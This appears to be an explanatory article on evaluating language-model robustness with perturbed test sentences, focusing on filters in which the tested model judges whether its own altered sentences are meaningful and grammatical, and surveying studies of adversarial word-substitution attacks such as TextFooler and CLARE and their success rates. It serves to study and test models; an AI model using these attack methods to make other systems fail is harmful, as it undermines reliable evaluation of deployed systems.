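# Using a Language Model to Judge Whether Its Own Perturbed Test Sentences Are Meaningful and Grammatical

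## How a model checks its own altered test sentences

A language model is a program that predicts which words come next in a text, which lets it answer questions, sort documents or hold a conversation. Evaluators usually measure how well a model does such a task by giving it a fixed set of test sentences with known correct answers. In a robustness test, they add a second round, in which they slightly change the wording of each sentence and see whether the model's answer changes too. Software makes most of these changes, and it often produces nonsense or bad grammar. Some evaluators therefore filter the new sentences before the second round. A language model answers yes or no to whether each sentence is meaningful and grammatically correct, and only sentences that get a yes stay in the test. The filter is a self-judgement filter if the model being tested also does this checking.

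### The robustness test

A perturbation is any small, deliberate change to a test sentence, such as a swapped word, an inserted word, a typo or a rewording. The tested model is the language model whose robustness is being measured. The judge is the model, person or rule that decides whether a perturbed sentence may stay in the test.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether models explain their answers truthfully, contains a good example. The task is to decide whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the statement is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, assigned a probability of 99.8% to "leaves it open". After a program inserted the word "greyish" before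 "building", the model assigned 93.8% to "supports", even though the building's colour has nothing to do with where the man is.

Evaluators usually summarize such a test by its failure rate, the share of perturbed sentences on which the tested model gives a wrong or changed answer. These two counts can differ. In the sweeping example the official answer is "supports", so the inserted word turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is a failure only if the evaluator counts changed answers. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for making such edits, reports a kind of edit that barely moved any model's overall accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers, because it made some right answers wrong and corrected others by accident.

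Both ways of counting assume that the perturbed sentence should still get an answer, and the same one as before. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) compared a range of tests that edit a model's input. They point out that such tests depend on the quality of the edit and on the model's understanding of it, but don't check either.

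Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested how often this assumption holds. They wrote software that perturbs text in fourteen ways and showed 20 people samples of its output beside the original text. One batch contained typos and other changes to the letters of single words, repeated words, verbs in the wrong number ("What do a barometer measure?") and verbs in a different tense. On average, participants found 94% of these sentences understandable and the same in meaning as the original. The other batch contained sentences with a missing word, dictionary synonyms in place of the original words, a negation added or removed, or a few words reordered. Participants found only 39% of these still meaningful and consistent with the recorded correct answer. Another 12% made sense but needed a different answer, and 49% no longer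 made sense.

The 94% and the 39% are not strictly comparable, because participants answered a question about meaning for one batch and a question about the task's correct answer for the other. The 49% also averages four kinds of edit that probably differ a good deal. Still, material that is half meaningless is a poor basis for scoring a model.

In Moradi and Samwald's study, three annotators read the sentences with deletions, synonyms and negations, corrected the stored answer where they could and discarded the rest, until they had 200 usable sentences for each of five test sets. This took about a minute per sentence, so a test with 10,000 perturbed sentences would take one person nearly 170 hours, which largely explains why evaluators want to automate the work. The annotators did not check the reordered sentences, on the assumption that reordering would not change the meaning, even though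 the user study had classed reordering as risky. RoBERTa, one of the four models in the experiment, fell from 93.1 to 78.5 on a question-classification task when the words were reordered. Some of that drop is due to the model and some, quite possibly, to unreadable questions.

### Four requirements

People who ask for a "good" perturbed sentence may want any of four properties. A grammatical sentence has the right form. A meaningful sentence makes sense to a reader. A meaning-preserving sentence means the same as the original. A sentence is label-preserving if the original label (the correct answer stored with the test item) is still correct.

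A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might be tested on the line "The acting is superb", for which the stored answer is "positive".

| Perturbed sentence | Grammatical | Meaningful | Meaning-preserving | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting are superb. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The acting is diagonal. | yes | no | no | no |
| The music is superb. | yes | yes | no | yes |
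| The acting is hardly superb. | yes | yes | no | no |

Rewording a sentence can change its correct label without changing its meaning only in a different kind of task, such as classifying messages as formal or casual. "Sorry, can't make it" and "I regret that I cannot attend" mean the same thing, but the first is casual and the second is formal.

A judge that sees only the altered sentence "The acting is hardly superb" has every reason to accept it, because it is fluent and sensible and nothing in it shows that it was originally praise. The tested model then correctly answers "negative", but this counts as a failure because the answer key still lists "positive". A judge with better grammar or better sense would not help, because the missing information is in the original sentence. In the risky batch of the user study, a judge that never erred about sense would have kept 39 + 12 = 51 of every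 100 sentences, and 12 of those 51, nearly a quarter, would have had the wrong answer in the key.

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task as much as on the words. One of Moradi and Samwald's perturbations turns "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into a question about which planet is *not* known by that name. Mars is no longer a correct answer, but the label still holds because the question comes from a test set for classifying questions by type, and the edit doesn't change the type.

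Requiring correct grammar suits perturbations that should keep a sentence grammatical, such as synonym substitutions, insertions and rewordings. A typo test contains faulty sentences by design, so a strict grammar check would remove all of them.

A valid sentence is a perturbed sentence that meets the evaluators' stated requirements, which for this filter are meaning and grammar by human standards. The judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance keeps an invalid sentence, such as "The acting is diagonal", and a false rejection discards a valid one, such as "The music is superb". Accepting "The acting is hardly superb" is correct by these definitions, even though the evaluators' question did not cover what they needed to know.

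### The filter step by step

A program or a language model first generates candidates. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), for instance, a program picks four places in a test item and tries 20 random adjectives or adverbs in each. This produces 80 candidates, many of them strange.

The evaluators then put each candidate sentence into a fixed prompt and send it to the judge. The prompt could ask, "Is the following sentence meaningful and grammatically correct? Answer only yes or no." A script reads the reply. The model may reply "Yes", "yes." or "Yes, although it is a little odd", so the evaluators need a rule for each. They keep the sentences that get a yes and discard the others. The tested model then does its real task on the remaining sentences.

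If the judge accepts k of n candidates and the tested model fails on f of those k, the failure rate is f/k. The judge affects this rate only by deciding which sentences are counted. With a self-judgement filter, the same model judges the sentences and answers the test questions, so its verdicts determine k and its answers determine how many of those k are failures. The two jobs can run in separate sessions so that the model has no record of its verdicts when it does the task, but it has the same gaps in what it can understand in both sessions.

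### Choices in the design

Published filters mostly depart from this plain form somewhere, and the departures affect how much a yes is worth.

The judge can be shown the new text alone, as Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. To find out which parts of a model handle the difference between living and lifeless things, they built 20,000 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, received each opening with a question about sense but not grammar: "Does the following incomplete sentence prefix make logical and semantic sense so far?" They told it to ignore the abrupt ending and to answer strictly with yes or no.

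Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, ranked 20 models by how well they answered 80 benchmark questions and four rewordings of each, written by GPT-5.2. Because rewordings sometimes change a question's meaning, a second prompt assigns the role of strict equivalence judge, provides the original and a numbered list of candidates, and requires a YES or NO for each candidate. To get a YES, a candidate must have the same intent, constraints and meaning as the original, with nothing added or removed. Only candidates that get a YES are kept.

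A judge that applied this equivalence prompt correctly would reject "The acting is hardly superb". It would also reject "The music is superb", which a sentiment test could have used, and it would have no reason to reject a clumsy or ungrammatical rewording that kept the meaning. The equivalence question is therefore not just a stricter version of the question about meaning and grammar, since each would filter out some sentences that the other would let through.

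Another reason to look at the original is that real text is messy. A judge that sees only the edited sentence will attribute faults already in the original to the perturbation. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) edits texts to test concept probes, small classifiers that read a concept out of a model's internal activity. Its two judge models rated many unedited informal texts as non-fluent, so the study counts a loss of fluency only when the original passed and the edited version did not.

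Before the model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to the word "Yes". This probability is more informative than the written answer, which looks the same whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Punzo and colleagues therefore used the probability and kept a pair only if both openings scored above 0.90. The scores clustered near 1.0, so even this high cut-off kept 16,305 of the 20,000 pairs.

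The researchers also read 200 pairs and judged all of them meaningful. The paper's term for the source of these pairs, "pre-filtered dataset", could mean either the pairs before filtering or those that passed the filter. If the 200 had already passed, the check suggests that false acceptances were rare but gives no information about false rejections. If they had not yet been filtered, the filter would have rejected about 37 of them at its overall rejection rate, and by the researchers' judgment all of those would have been false rejections.

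Siegel and colleagues ranked the altered sentences instead of using a cut-off. In the 2024 paper, they used Llama-2-70b-chat to identify insertions that did not make sense, and kept the best 20% for each test item, or 16 of the 80. They acknowledge that incoherent text could still get through. In the 2025 paper, they used Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, checked its top 20% by hand, found many sentences "highly unnatural", and kept only the top 5%. The paper's printed examples include the "greyish" building and a class that would "exultantly enjoy a field trip", both of which presumably passed this stricter filter.

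The fault here may lie with the fixed share rather than with Qwen's judgement. If only three of 80 random insertions are good, a 20% rule still keeps 16, however well the judge ranks them. If 40 are good, it discards 24 of them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, go further and keep only the candidate that a language model ranks highest for naturalness and coherence. That surely raises the average quality, but even the best candidate may not be good enough.

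Evaluators also have to decide how many criteria to put in one question. If the model answers no to "is this meaningful and grammatical?", they can't tell which criterion the sentence failed. Two separate questions would show this but double the number of calls. *Decodability Is Not Validity* separately records whether the edit changed what it should have changed, whether it left the target alone, whether fluency dropped and whether anything else in the meaning shifted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) varies the criterion with the kind of perturbation. For rewordings and noisy input, the judge checks that the problem's content and answer are intact. For distracting text around the problem, it checks that the text is irrelevant. For the family of perturbations in which instructions conflict, this judge is the only check on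 meaning, so no other check would catch its errors.

The simplest way to handle a rejected sentence is to delete it, and Punzo and colleagues delete the whole pair if either half fails. An evaluator can also generate a new candidate and ask again. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus corrects any that fail, and Sonnet judges the corrected version. Every rewrite must also pass five mechanical checks, including one that its length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. PromptAttack, a method in which a model writes attacks on itself, restores the original sentence. These policies produce different failure rates from the same verdicts.

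Some evaluators try to prevent bad sentences through the generation prompt. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) asks the generating model for ten one-word insertions that keep the sentence "grammatically correct and natural". The researchers then read 150 of the results, 50 from each of three datasets, and found them meaningful and coherent. The instruction reduces the need for a judge, but the quality of the unread sentences depends on whether the generator followed it.

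### Who judges, and how often it is the tested model

The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, two models judged the same edits under the same instructions. A Qwen model accepted between 44% and 72% of the study's placebo edits, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted between 88% and 97%. Their agreement ranged from .06 to .55 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. The study requires both models to accept an edit and describes the result as a filter, "not verified correctness". The disagreement did little harm here because the study's rankings came out much the same with and without the rejected edits, but a failure rate from a single judge has no such safeguard.

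Most of the filters described here use a judge that is not one of the tested models. Punzo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Their judge is much larger than all four, though it belongs to the same family as the Llama model. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a language model to keep only rewordings that preserve the meaning, then tests guard models, which are classifiers that score responses for safety.

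Published tests in which the tested model alone decides which sentences to keep seem to be rare, though there appears to be no count of them. Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70b-chat to filter sentences for a test of three Llama-2 base models. Meta made this judge by further training the largest of the three, so it is closely related to a tested model but not identical to it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. GPT-4o writes the altered questions and answers yes or no to whether each of its edits is coherent, and it is also one of the three tested models, alongside GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, this check acts as a filter only if a "no" removes the question.

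In the clearest case, the 2025 test by Siegel and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct chose the sentences and was then one of the 75 models tested on them. The filter was a self-judgement only for Qwen, since the other 74 models were tested on sentences that a different model had chosen.

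## The case for letting the tested model judge

The simplest argument for a model judge is that it costs less than human judges. For *FLUKE*, a robustness test built around linguistic changes such as negation, the passive voice and dialect, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers 12 euro an hour to check the altered sentences. They spent 7,233 euro for about 6,800 usable sentences, or a little over one euro each. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) reports that a locally run model took 4.71 seconds on average to rewrite a text and verify the result. At that rate, 10,000 sentences would take about 13 hours of machine time.

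People who check by hand usually read only a sample, which lets them estimate how many bad sentences a test contains but not remove the ones they didn't read. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* instead used automatic checks, including a model judge, on all 5,673 candidates generated from 100 problems, and discarded 1,200.

Suitable annotators may also be hard to find. For rewrites into Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, Otmakhova and colleagues could use only annotators from Singapore. A medical test would need people who can tell a nonsensical claim from an unfamiliar one. The work also has to be repeated for new models, because a test that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes fixed robustness datasets as increasingly limited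 for this reason. An automatic filter lets evaluators build a fresh test for each new model.

These arguments support any automatic judge, and a second model would be just as fast as the tested one. But with self-judgement, evaluators don't have to choose or pay for another model, or send it confidential text. If the tested model is the most capable one available, any other model is also likely to be worse at judging the sentences.

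### SelfPrompt

*SelfPrompt*, by Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the fullest published attempt at self-evaluation. They object that earlier robustness benchmarks need a lot of manual annotation and poorly suit specialised fields such as medicine and biology, so they have the tested model write its own test.

The test sentences come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). A program leaves about a third of the facts unchanged, gives another third a wrong subject or object, and gives the rest a wrong relation. A template, or the tested model itself, turns each fact into a sentence such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic." The tested model then rewrites the sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning but make it likely to be misclassified. The same model then classifies the original and rewritten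 sentences as true, wrong entity or wrong relation.

Some models write better sentences than others, which would make their scores hard to compare. Pei and colleagues therefore add a filter to keep sentence quality similar across models. The filter calculates two scores between 0 and 1 for each sentence, rather than asking the model a yes-or-no question, and keeps the sentence only if both scores are high enough.

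The fluency score depends on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. If P is the perplexity and L = ln(P + e − 1), the score is (1 − e^(−5/L)) / (1 − e^(−5)), which is 1 for perfectly predictable text and falls towards 0 as the text becomes less predictable. The cut-off is 0.69, which keeps sentences with a perplexity below about 74 if perplexity is averaged over tokens in the usual way.

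The other score measures how faithful the perturbed sentence is to the original. A program converts both sentences into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content) and calculates their cosine similarity c, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The score is (e^(5c) − e^(−5)) / (e^5 − e^(−5)), and its cut-off of 0.60 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.90. Pei and colleagues chose both cut-offs from the spread of scores in samples of 500 sentences and report no comparison with human judgements.

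One reason to doubt that this makes the scores comparable is that the rewriting prompt calls for a sentence with the same meaning but also specifies that its label should be one of the two wrong ones. A model that follows the second instruction literally might write "Alan Turing works in the field of opera". This is fluent and may well be close enough to the original to pass the filter. The model would then lose a point for correctly recognising that the sentence is false.

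The other problem is that sentences of equal fluency and fidelity can differ in difficulty. On general facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.3% on the original sentences to 43.2% on its own rewrites, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60.3% to 61.2%. Pei and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini is more robust because OpenAI released it later. It may equally be that GPT-4o is better at writing sentences that cause errors. When each model writes its own test, the score depends on both how hard it makes the sentences and how well it handles them, and a quality filter can't separate the two.

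### Failing by its own standard

So far the tested model has served as a cheap substitute for a human judge. There is also an argument that its verdicts are valuable in a way no other judge's are. Published studies don't appear to state this argument explicitly, so what follows is a reconstruction.

If a model judges a sentence meaningful and grammatical and then mishandles it, nobody can excuse the failure by saying the sentence was nonsense to the model. The model has failed by its own standard, whether or not people would have accepted the sentence.

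This seems right, but the test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its own verdicts, while robustness ordinarily concerns sentences that people find acceptable. For example, suppose a model can't cope with double negatives and rejects "They were not unafraid of the robots" as ungrammatical. The filter removes every such sentence, so the model may look perfectly consistent, yet a user who writes one will still get a bad answer. Conversely, a model that accepts gibberish and answers it erratically is inconsistent by its own standard, but this may never matter to people who write normal English.

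The argument also depends on which question the judge answered. Accepting "The acting is hardly superb" as meaningful and grammatical doesn't commit a model to calling the review positive, so the model doesn't contradict itself by changing its answer. It does contradict itself if it agrees that two questions mean the same thing and then answers them differently.

For example, in *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that other models would get them wrong. DeepSeek-V3, an open model and one of the eight tested, judged whether each rewording was still the same question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 391 of the original questions correctly. For 41.69% of these, it accepted a rewording as equivalent and then answered it wrongly. Part of this gap between judging and answering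 may come from the prompts, since the model was told to reason before giving a verdict but to answer without any explanation.

Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o wrote each kind of change, measured by how often human checkers accepted it, and how well GPT-4o coped with that change when tested. GPT-4o wrote all their altered sentences and was also one of the tested models, so if it had handled well whatever it wrote well, the test would have revealed little about it. Checkers accepted 86% of its dialect rewrites, for example, yet dialect caused it considerable trouble. They accepted only 50% of its changes to word derivation (such as "killed" to "assassinated"), which disturbed its answers less.

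This is encouraging for self-made tests, but the evidence is weak. It concerns writing sentences rather than judging them, and the paper lists acceptance rates for only fourteen kinds of change. With fourteen points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

### How closely model judges agree with people

Evaluators who want to know about robustness on valid sentences need a judge whose verdicts resemble human ones. Several studies report agreement above 90%, but such figures depend heavily on how many of the sentences were good to begin with. Suppose that people consider 950 of 1,000 perturbed sentences valid, and compare two judges:

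| | Judge that always says yes | Judge that catches half the bad sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Valid sentences kept | 950 | 925 |
| Valid sentences discarded | 0 | 25 |
| Invalid sentences kept | 50 | 25 |
| Invalid sentences discarded | 0 | 25 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 |

The first judge, which always says yes, is useless as a filter, but its raw agreement with people is 0.95, the same as the second judge's. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random but kept their overall rates of yes and no. The second judge says yes 95% of the time, as people do, so p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 and κ = 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47. For the first judge, p_e is 0.95, the same as p_o, so κ is 0.

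Kappa becomes unstable when bad sentences are very rare. If only 2 of 100 sentences are invalid, a judge that accepts all 100 has a kappa of 0. Changing its verdict on one of the invalid sentences raises kappa to 0.66.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to self-judgement. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. Three experts and GPT-5 then judged whether each change had damaged information needed for the original answer, which is a question about label preservation rather than grammar. For each combination of benchmark and perturbation, the experts labelled 35 items (840 in total) and GPT-5 labelled 100 (2,400 in total). GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, although it used less reasoning when answering than when judging. Its verdicts agreed with the experts'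 94.0% of the time.

However, GPT-5 flagged only 5 of the 2,400 items. If those 2,400 included the 840 that people labelled, the 6% disagreement comes to about 50 items, and in at least 45 of them people must have considered the item damaged while GPT-5 accepted it. A judge that accepted every item would have agreed with people about as often. Romanou and colleagues conclude that 99.8% of the perturbed questions keep their crucial information, but that figure is GPT-5's estimate. Under the same assumption, the human estimate would be nearer 94%.

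They give no kappa for GPT-5 against the experts. Among the experts themselves, kappa was 0.714 and raw agreement was 0.892. For a yes-or-no label, these numbers imply that each expert flagged about a quarter of the items. This is puzzling, because GPT-5 couldn't then have agreed with them 94% of the time while flagging almost none. Perhaps the statistics come from different samples or different versions of the labels.

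Romanou and colleagues checked paraphrases separately. GPT-4o, which was not one of the tested models, wrote the paraphrases and rated them on a five-point scale. Its rating matched the rounded average of three human ratings in 83.3% of cases. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.678. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the items in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was only 0.447.

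About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, and Romanou and colleagues warn that so little variation makes chance-corrected statistics unstable. They also included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to anchor the low end of the human scale. If the comparison with GPT-4o included these, recognising them would raise the weighted kappa considerably. The figures are consistent with a judge that can spot an obviously bad paraphrase but is poor at telling a good one from a very good one.

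*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher agreement. GPT-4.1-mini reworded benchmark questions, and a rewording stayed in the test only if GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model trained to detect entailment all accepted it as equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the more than twenty tested models, so it helped judge its own test questions. Five annotators then checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the filter on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark.

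According to the study, the filter had kept these pairs, so the result is good evidence that false acceptances were rare, at 2% to 3% of the kept rewordings. It doesn't measure false rejections. It also doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because people might have approved nearly as large a share of the rewordings before filtering.

Yu and colleagues compared overall acceptance rates instead. DeepSeek-V3, which was both judge and tested model, accepted 87.46% of the rewordings for TruthfulQA, and a majority of at least three graduate students accepted 83.00% of a sample of 500. These rates don't show how often the model and the students agreed on individual items. If both rates applied to the same items, agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and kappa anywhere from below zero to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's approval was also part of the reward when Yu and colleagues trained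 the rewording model, so the training may have favoured sentences that this judge wrongly accepts.

In the study by Otmakhova and colleagues, people checked whether each text followed the instruction, made sense, and was fluent and grammatical. They accepted 93% of GPT-4o's changes of style, 61% of its compound words and 50% of its derivations. A judge that always said yes would therefore have agreed with them 93% of the time on style and 50% on derivations. Some of the rejected sentences were presumably good English that failed to make the requested change, so the share of meaningful and grammatical sentences was probably higher than these figures. Because people did all the judging, the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have been a good judge of its own sentences.

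### When the sentences are already good

A defender of the filter could accept all this and reply that a weak judge does little harm if the generator rarely makes mistakes. If 98% of the candidates are valid and the judge catches none of the invalid 2%, those sentences can shift the failure rate by at most two percentage points.

A 2% share of bad paraphrases hardly matters for a model that fails on 30% of sentences, but strong models often lose much less than that. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.38 points of accuracy to any of three kinds of paraphrase, and bad paraphrases at that 2% rate could account for the whole loss.

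The reply also depends on a good generator. *NLP Verification* (2024) found many invalid sentences among rewordings by Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. For example, Vicuna changed "Where did my period go??" to "Could you tell me where my period went?" The new sentence is grammatical but takes the question too literally, so a judge that saw only that sentence might well accept it. Generators have since improved, but in the more recent *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, most variants from methods without constraints on meaning still failed verification. Those methods had seemed very successful at causing errors before the invalid variants were removed.

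Better models don't entirely remove the problem, because the easiest way to keep a sentence valid is to change very little. Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on TruthfulQA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Of the rewordings by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, 98.71% passed, but only 5.11% reached the study's threshold for high diversity. For the model that Yu and colleagues had trained to cause errors, 87.46% passed and 80.41% reached that threshold. A weak filter is therefore safest with small changes, which are also the least likely to expose a failure. DeepSeek-V3's rewordings came closer to combining validity and diversity, with 96.41% passing and 55.19% highly diverse, but DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own work.

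## The case for human judges

Researchers take human verdicts as correct whenever they measure a model judge's agreement with people, because meaning and grammar are facts about the speakers of a language. "The acting are superb" is bad English only because English speakers don't build sentences that way, and a sentence is meaningful if they can make sense of it. On this view, people set the standard, and language models, grammar checkers and similarity scores are stand-ins for them. A model is therefore wrong if it rejects a sentence that speakers readily accept.

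English speakers as a group decide whether a sentence is meaningful and grammatical. One person can misread a sentence, hurry, or speak a different variety of English, so a single person's judgment is also only evidence of what speakers accept.

### Resetting the standard to match people

The choice of standard can change a robustness result almost completely. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail, should count as a success only if it also meets a set of linguistic constraints. They illustrated four kinds with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A third constraint, on overlap with the original text, rules out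 heavy misspelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is passable grammar, but it breaks the fourth constraint because a reader may suspect that someone has altered the text.

Morris and colleagues applied this to two programs, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70.

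Using an automatic grammar checker, they also found that 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors, such as "a grates, lanky flick". People judged whether short film reviews looked computer-altered and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then rebuilt TextFooler with limits based on human judgments. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings, and raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They also generated new examples at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, the level at which people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. Finally, they used the grammar checker to reject changes that introduced new errors.

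On three sets of reviews, the average meaning rating rose from between 3.05 and 3.41 to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail, fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points across five datasets. It fell from 85.0% to 13.9% for IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% for Yelp reviews.

The target was BERT, a small model by today's standards, so these rates are not evidence about current systems. But the target and search method stayed the same, so the fall shows how much a validity standard can change a score. Tight limits also exclude good sentences, so the fall doesn't mean that over 70% of the attempts had produced bad ones. The new limits rightly stopped TextFooler from turning "hardly memorable" into "just memorable". They apparently also stopped it from turning "a passable date film" into "a presentable date film", which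 many readers would probably accept.

The grammar checker contributed little to the fall in the attacks' success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the limits on meaning, the success rate rose by less than two points on every dataset. When they removed the limit on word similarity and kept the other two checks, the rate recovered to between 53% and 87%. A filter that checked only grammar would have let most of these attacks through.

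The looser standard had also distorted the comparison between TextFooler and the genetic algorithm. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but under identical constraints the genetic algorithm did slightly better, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones.

### What readers make of altered sentences

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, with 378 adults, nine attacks and over 3,000 texts. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words, and a sentiment classifier had misclassified all the altered ones. Participants first saw single texts, some original and some altered. They labelled each one positive or negative, said whether it followed the rules of grammar, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals,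 said whether the changes had added grammatical errors, and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the label recorded in the dataset. They disagreed with the dataset on the other 28%, compared with 11% of the untouched reviews, so the perturbations account for about 17 points of the disagreement. Average clarity was 2.60 for altered texts and 3.44 for originals. Meaning preservation averaged 2.11, close to the answer "somehow". Participants reported added errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7%.

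The averages conceal large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Errors added | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 55.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 29.0% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 34.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 50.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 40.6% | 2.60 | 2.11 |

CLARE added the fewest errors of the nine attacks, and its texts were the second clearest, but readers recovered the original sentiment barely more often than chance. TextFooler damaged the grammar of half its texts, but readers still recovered the sentiment of 86%. The likely explanation is that CLARE and BAE choose replacements with a model that predicts a missing word from the words around it. "Terrible" fits most gaps that "superb" fits, so such a model easily supplies a fluent word with the opposite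 meaning.

A filter for meaning and grammar would therefore pass more of CLARE's sentences than TextFooler's, even though TextFooler's are better suited to a sentiment test. Human judges would produce the same result if they were asked only about meaning and grammar, because they wouldn't be checking whether the sentiment label is still correct.

People are also unreliable judges of their own sentences. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in film reviews so that RoBERTa would misclassify the sentiment. The workers had to preserve meaning and grammar, and they saw the model's new prediction after each round of changes. Their changes caused a misclassification in 48.8% of 170 reviews.

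Other people then rated the rewrites and found that only 58% of those that had fooled the model kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automatic attacks. Of the human rewrites that had not fooled the model, 90% kept their sentiment. So in many of the apparent successes, the review's sentiment had changed and the model had correctly detected it. The writers knew they had to preserve the sentiment, and presumably most of them thought they had, but they also wanted the model to fail. That is a good reason to have someone other than the writer judge a sentence, whether the writer is a person or a model.

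In this study, TextFooler's rewrites kept their sentiment 93% of the time, even though Morris and colleagues' raters had given its IMDB examples only 3.41 for meaning. Both results can hold because a long review can lose precision in several places and still be clearly favourable.

### How many sentences the AdvGLUE judges rejected

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The paper's detailed results for word-level attacks don't support that claim, because automatic filters removed most of the discarded examples.

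One filter dropped examples that fooled the model they were made for but not two others. Averaged over attacks, this removed between 41% and 64% of the examples, depending on the task. But a sentence that fails to fool a second model may still be good English with its meaning intact. Another filter removed a further 16% to 39% because more than 15% of their words had changed. Human judges saw only the remaining 15% to 23% and rejected between 53% and 71% of those, well short of 90%. These remaining sentences were also an unusual group, since all of them had fooled three models, and changing a sentence's meaning is one way to do that.

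Wang and colleagues had five people do the original task on each sentence, for example by choosing positive or negative, and kept the sentence if at least four of them agreed on the original label. This tests directly whether the label is preserved. Because the judges weren't asked whether a sentence was valid, they didn't need to decide what "meaningful" means. The method also lets through typos and bad grammar that don't confuse the judges. Wang and colleagues intended this, because some of their attacks work by inserting typos.

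### Where human judgement falls short

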